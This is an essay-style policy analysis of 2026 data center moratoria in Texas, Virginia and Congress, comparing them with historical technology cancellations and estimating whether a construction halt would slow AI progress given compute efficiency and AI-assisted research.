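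The second halt did not work as announced. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that in October two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions regulators had taken since the order. An automated system had kept approving construction permits. TCEQ suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

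Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the temporary moratorium "a scam" and said he would probably lift it on November 4, the day after the election. Hinojosa won. On November 13 Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again.

The stated reason was weak. Abbott's September letter had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". By November 5 ERCOT had answers from 433 of the 465 projects, which it considered enough for a meaningful analysis, but it did not plan to publish its full findings until December 10. Regulators resumed permitting without the results Abbott had said they needed. His office may have thought collecting the data was the important step, but it had not said so before the election.

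One of the first permits was for a gas-fired power plant with 35 turbines and about 750 megawatts of capacity. It will serve a $24 billion data center that SpaceX has proposed at Starbase, in the far south of the state. The resumption applied to environmental permits, and Abbott had made grid connections depend on a completed audit, so projects with their own power plants, like SpaceX's, can benefit most from the change.

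### What Abbott's successor can do

Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passed permanent protections. The laws she wants would end subsidies, ban nondisclosure agreements and give communities a say in where data centers go. Developers would also have to show that households would not pay more for power or water. Since the election, Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, adding that she hated how they were taking advantage of Texas.

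Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, so developers had about two months to get permits under Abbott. She said before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", which suggests that projects approved in those months could keep theirs. The promise of a halt may have encouraged companies to hurry, as the nuclear industry did when it expected opposition. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought the rush would also lead Democrats to press her for a harder line, and that an early deal between her and developers had become less likely.

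As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose new chairs for the utility commission and TCEQ. She can nominate commissioners as seats become vacant, but the state senate has to confirm them. Permanent rules will take longer, because the legislature meets from January 12 and most laws it passes in the spring would not take effect until September 1, 2027.

The tax exemption is in more immediate danger than the data centers. A bill to repeal it has the support of 23 senators, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Repeal would raise the cost of new equipment without requiring the state to close or refuse any data centers. Because owners replace servers often, it could also affect sites already running, unless the law let them keep the exemption.

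### The elections and the call for a national halt

On the day Abbott lost, communities across 10 states held 41 local votes on data centers. All but one went in favor of restrictions or against development, according to Ballotpedia figures that Mesa reports. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. These communities were not typical, since a town is unlikely to vote on data centers unless somebody there already objects to one. But opponents rarely win 40 of 41 votes on any subject, even when they choose where to hold them.

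The effect on other races is less clear. In an NBC exit poll reported by Mesa, 56 percent of respondents said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and the answers don't show which candidates benefited. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause. A Daily Yonder analysis, summarized on McLaren's page, found mixed effects in rural counties with data centers. Abbott's defeat is equally hard to interpret, because he had halted approvals himself. Voters may have doubted that he meant it or rejected him for other reasons.

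National polls consistently find that most Americans oppose data centers near them. A Gallup survey in March and a Heatmap poll in June both found that about seven in ten opposed one in their area, while TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a lower figure. Someone can object to a nearby data center and still want the country to build more elsewhere, so these polls probably overstate support for ending the buildout altogether.

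The opposition is bipartisan. Most of the projects cancelled in 2025 were in Republican states such as Kentucky and Indiana, usually in counties that had voted for Trump. Miquel Vila, who leads research at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that Democrats tend to object to the environmental effects, while Republicans object to secrecy, higher utility rates and the changing character of their area. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national opposition groups. Rogelberg found little evidence for this, and experts described the opposition as organic.

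Two weeks after the election, supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to delay approvals for 12 months for data centers and for electrical substations, which new sites need for power (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Existing data centers seem to have created opponents even in Loudoun, which is often called the data center capital of the United States and is where the industry should have the most allies. Similarly, residents fighting two new proposals in Fayetteville, Georgia, cited resentment of the data center they already had. The Loudoun pause does not close any existing site, and the county can still approve new ones when it ends.

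Congress had not imposed a national moratorium on new data centers by early December 2026. More than 250 environmental groups had asked for one in December 2025, and by August 2026 members had introduced bills for one in both chambers. A narrower bill to protect electricity customers had passed a committee. In late November, several leading House Democrats also called for a moratorium. One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the rules for House debates, who wanted "an immediate change to the status quo". Developers can avoid a local or state moratorium by building in another state, but a national one would remove that option.

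## Could the AI buildout be reversed?

Reversing the AI buildout could mean that a town refuses a data center, a state or country halts new construction, a government shuts down operating data centers, or AI development itself stops. Refusals became common in 2026, and a few states halted some construction. Shutting down operating data centers would be much harder. Stopping AI development would take different laws, because companies could keep improving their models in existing data centers.

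| Outcome | Closest historical case | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| One site refused | Wyhl, where protests stopped a German reactor before construction | Local councils, voters, courts |
| New construction halted | Switzerland's 2017 ban on new reactors | States, Congress, or the companies and their lenders |
| Working data centers shut down | Germany's nuclear exit | Congress or a state legislature |
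| AI development stopped | None; the Super Collider in part | Congress, together with other governments |

The Swiss law let owners keep what they had already built. A moratorium on new data centers would have the same advantage. It would also be easy to undo. The Swiss government proposed lifting its ban after eight years.

Closing working data centers would take away something their owners and customers use every day. Germany made closing its reactors cheaper by giving owners about 32 years to earn back the cost of each one. A government could similarly let data center owners run their present servers but not replace them. If the companies' accounting estimates of how long servers last are right, most sites would be empty in about six years. The owners would probably still sue, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

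A halt to AI development has no close precedent among the cancelled airliners, reactors and accelerators. Congress cancelled a single machine, the Super Collider, but the research continued and physicists found the Higgs boson in Europe.

### Why a reversal is unlikely

The buildout does not depend on a yearly appropriation that a legislature could cut, or on any one company. Even without Amazon, the largest spender, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $500 billion between them in 2026.

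AI also has users, which Zwentendorf, Shoreham and the Super Collider never had. Their number is in dispute. A headline in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) refers to questions about OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, but even half that would far exceed the population of the United States. These users would notice if a government shut down working data centers. They have much less reason to defend any particular site, because someone in Ohio can use a data center in Texas without knowing it exists. But people who live next to a proposed site have a specific project to oppose. So AI's popularity probably protects the technology more than it protects any proposed data center.

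Germany had to close 19 reactors, whereas Texas alone has 335 data centers. Even a company facing a national moratorium can build abroad. Doing so would take time and money, but the option means that no single government can end the buildout everywhere.

The AI industry can also cite rivalry with China as a reason to keep building. Supporters of the American supersonic transport lost a similar argument, about competition from Concorde, once Concorde looked weak. American politicians could dismiss the Chinese threat in the same way only if Chinese developers fell far behind or gave up.

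The federal government also supports the buildout. President Trump can veto a national moratorium until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, still firmly opposed a pause in November 2026. Guthrie's party was about to lose its majority, but Trump can use his veto whichever party has the majority.

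### What earlier cases of restraint had in common

The belief that nobody can stop a strategically valuable technology is older than the data centers. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas disputed it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which surveys technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned. The survey is very broad. It includes:

- nuclear-powered aircraft, which fell to worries about risk and cost;
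- radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up;
- Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, which nobody built;
- OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet;
- an American military program of the 1980s to develop "machines that think", whose funding went to more practical computing in the early 1990s.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are abandoned, partly because they remember dangerous new weapons better than ones that were proposed but never built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between agencies ended it.

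For most of the technologies on this list, nobody knows how many comparable ones went ahead, which is a weakness of any collection of cancelled programs. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Governments considered or began 31 to 38 national programs and abandoned most of them. This is good evidence that rivalry does not force every country to continue, but weaker evidence that countries will stop after spending heavily, since some had only considered a program. Nuclear weapons programs also had no paying customers, unlike the AI buildout.

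Maas names three features that seem to have helped past restraint but were absent or weaker for AI: a long and uncertain path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control of the technology, and public aversion. The essay adds that AI lacks many of the features that made international weapons bans possible.

The first two of these still favor the industry. Several competing companies already sell AI services and don't have to finish some final machine first. Polls, ballot measures and moratoria in 2026 show that public aversion has grown a great deal since 2022. But people object to the buildings, power bills and secrecy at least as much as to AI, so those who would vote against a data center may keep using the services it runs.

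Some AI developers have also begun to ask for limits. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment research (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose the length itself, but Boeing never volunteered to slow down its supersonic transport program.

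### Why a reversal is possible

Past spending protects the AI buildout from cancellation less than it protects a reactor, because so much of the cost is still to come. Every year the companies must decide again whether to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings, so their boards and lenders have repeated chances to refuse, much as Congress had with the airliner.

Short-lived chips add to this dependence, though more slowly than a six-year life suggests. Capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, which is growth of about 70 percent a year. If chip purchases had grown at that rate for six years and then stopped, and every chip lasted exactly six years, only about 3 percent of the stock (by purchase cost) would retire in the first year, because most of it would be new. After three years 17 percent would be gone, and after five years 57 percent. Nearly all existing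 capacity would therefore keep running through a short interruption, but most of it would be lost in a long one.

A construction moratorium would not have even this effect, because owners could still put new chips into existing buildings. If the new chips did more work with the same electricity, capacity would keep growing at those sites without further council approval.

Local control over land and state control over electricity give opponents many veto points. But each veto covers only one area, and the clearest distinguishing feature of the cancelled programs was that former supporters turned against them. By that measure, the buildout looks more vulnerable than it did a year ago. Greg Abbott of Texas is the best-known former supporter to turn against it, and Congress has shifted too. In July 2026, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on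 Capitol Hill* that a pause was not under consideration when the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up data center legislation. By November, several senior Democrats were demanding one.

The two parties agree mainly that data centers should cover their own costs. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). One Senate Democrat blocked it in September because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). The Washington Examiner instead presented the dispute as election tactics in its headline, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026).

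Whatever the motive, the failure left electricity customers without federal protection, and opponents of the buildout could still use that grievance. A stronger law might help the industry in the long run by removing the cost it imposes on the most people, so politicians who want the buildout to continue have a good reason to pass one.

### If the money runs out

A financial collapse could halt construction faster than any legislature could, with company boards, banks and bond investors making the decisions. Amazon, Google and Meta were already spending more than their operations brought in, and other developers look weaker. According to a headline on Radar Digital's page, OpenAI's revenue is stagnant and the company is forecast to burn $45 billion in cash. If a large developer could no longer pay for the data center capacity it rents, the owners would have trouble repaying their lenders.

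The closest precedent is the nuclear plants that American utilities cancelled for economic reasons while Shoreham was under construction. Under the continuation rule, a fall in expected revenue lowers B, so companies would drop the sites that still needed most of their funding and finish the ones that were nearly ready. However, if a purchase contract carries a large penalty for cancelling, a company may take the chips anyway.

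Finished data centers would probably survive the bankruptcy of their owners, as the Seabrook nuclear plant did. Lenders who took one over could charge less than the original owner, because they would have much less capital to recover. A crash might then make computing cheaper for the remaining AI developers, while new construction stopped for years.

### If there is a serious AI accident

After Fukushima, Angela Merkel could act within days because governments already regulated every reactor and Germany had an earlier phase-out plan to return to. An American president would have neither advantage after an AI accident. The United States has no agency that licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. In December 2026, Congress had bills before it to create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none had become law.

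Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to place a moratorium on data center construction, and supporters could push it forward within days of an accident. The responses to Fukushima suggest that accidents change policy more readily where opponents are already organized, as opponents of data centers are.

A ban on new data centers may not address the accident that prompts it. If an AI system disabled a hospital network or helped someone make a weapon, the ban would leave that system running. The natural response would be to withdraw the model, which the company running it could do at once. Governments might then require tests before release, or restrict what AI agents may do without supervision. Construction would stop only if politicians used the accident to pass a measure they already wanted, or if frightened customers stopped paying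 for AI.

An AI accident could also do little to stop construction, just as the Three Mile Island accident did little to stop reactor construction in Sweden. The companies would have the same resources afterward, and public attention would fade.

### If power changes hands in Washington

Democrats won a landslide majority in the House and control of the Senate in the November elections, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Two weeks later, members and members-elect held a press conference at the Capitol to support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Some of them, including Jim McGovern, will have real power over what Congress does.

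Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, had threatened in July a national moratorium on data center construction if Democrats won the House. His position was that AI needed guardrails and that construction should halt if it did not get them. The moratorium is therefore a threat to use in bargaining over other rules, and the industry might avoid it by accepting them.

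The bill works in a similar way. Its halt would have no end date and would last until Congress enacted "legislation [...] that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". At present, opponents of the buildout have to get a new law through both chambers and past the president. If the bill passed, the companies would need a new law instead, and opponents could keep the halt in place by blocking that law at any stage. Austria's ban on nuclear power lasted for a similar reason.

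Trump would presumably veto the bill, so a national halt before 2029 would need either his agreement or many Republican votes to override him. Congress could try to avoid a direct veto by attaching conditions to spending bills. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who also called for the moratorium, is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. That department manages much of the country's federal land, and a spending bill could bar it from using money to approve data centers there. Opponents of the airliner used spending bills this way. But most data centers are on private land, and a president willing to risk a government shutdown can veto a spending bill too.

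Until 2029, the elections matter most in the states. Gina Hinojosa can halt state permits in Texas when she takes office in January, and Georgia's incoming governor has also promised a pause. Together they could delay many projects that need state approval, but not those already running. A president elected in 2028 on a promise to stop the buildout could sign a national moratorium, but by then the companies would have built for another two years.

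### Can Washington override the states?

Federal regulators could take away Suffolk County's veto over the Shoreham nuclear plant because nuclear plants need a federal license. Data centers don't need a comparable license, so forcing a data center on an unwilling county would normally require a new federal law overriding local zoning, one of the powers that local politicians guard most closely.

The federal government has mainly tried to override state laws on AI systems, rather than on land use. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against keeping a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law to replace them. The order said the draft should not override state rules on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting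 reforms. This left most decisions about data center sites to the states.

The House bill on electricity costs was similarly cautious, since it directed state regulators to consider a requirement but left the decision to them. A law overriding local vetoes is unlikely before 2029, because Democrats are about to control both chambers and many of them are calling for a halt. For now, local vetoes are probably more secure than either the buildout or a national moratorium.

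### Would a construction halt stop AI progress?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published evidence that better models may not need ever more data centers, so a halt to construction might not stop AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed how its models had improved since 2023. According to the passage on computing power, as given by 凤凰网, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs had. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

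That is a small part of what the industry already owns. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second if it works at 40 percent of its rated speed. Some 32,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000

The training computation needed to reach a given capability also falls by a factor of about six each year, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2028.

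Developers could also take over capacity from other uses. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest did other work, such as running cloud services and choosing what to show people on social media. If construction stopped, the leading developers could bid for that capacity and might roughly double their computing power. Prices would rise, and other users would have less capacity.

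Training runs are only part of the work, though. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Better algorithms come from trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial needs chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower without the data center buildout. If so, the sixfold yearly gain is partly a product of the buildout, and nobody can count on it to continue after a halt.

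In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need. This length has grown exponentially since 2019, alongside computing power. In their model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in computing means proportionally slower growth in what AI can do. If the model is right, a lasting construction halt would greatly slow AI progress. But the model excludes by assumption the possibility that now matters most, that AI could speed up its own improvement without more computing power.

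METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining the acceleration of its AI research and development. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. The uncertainty is large. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

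Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that contributes to the acceleration as well. Allowing for it brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula in which L is research labor, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments:

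speed of progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

If K and L both double, progress is twice as fast. If a halt holds K constant while AI doubles L, progress is still 1.46 times as fast as before. Halving K while L stays the same slows progress by 27 percent. The exponents are one researcher's guess, but for any plausible values, freezing computing power reduces the acceleration without stopping progress. Tadepalli concludes that the argument supports regulating the computing power used for research, which a moratorium on buildings would limit only indirectly.

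Kaplan's figures also have limits. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that "most" Claude models could leave out the strongest ones, which may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. A halt would also slow progress more if the next generation of models needed much larger runs, or if customer demand left few chips for research. A construction halt lasting a year or two would probably slow AI progress somewhat, but it would not hold AI at its present level.

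A government that wanted to stop AI development would therefore have to regulate the development itself. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to cover, but some leading models may fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. In November, Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation that go further. The principles, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a "speed limit" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Lawmakers would first have to define what counts as AI improving itself, a problem Lorica also raises.

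A pause becomes harder to enforce as training requires fewer chips. Several proposals for an international agreement rely on monitoring large groups of chips, assuming that nobody could build a dangerous model without one. backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored groups might already be enough, and another user replied that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding 32,000 chips than a data center that draws as much power as a city, and in two years a developer might need only a thousand chips.
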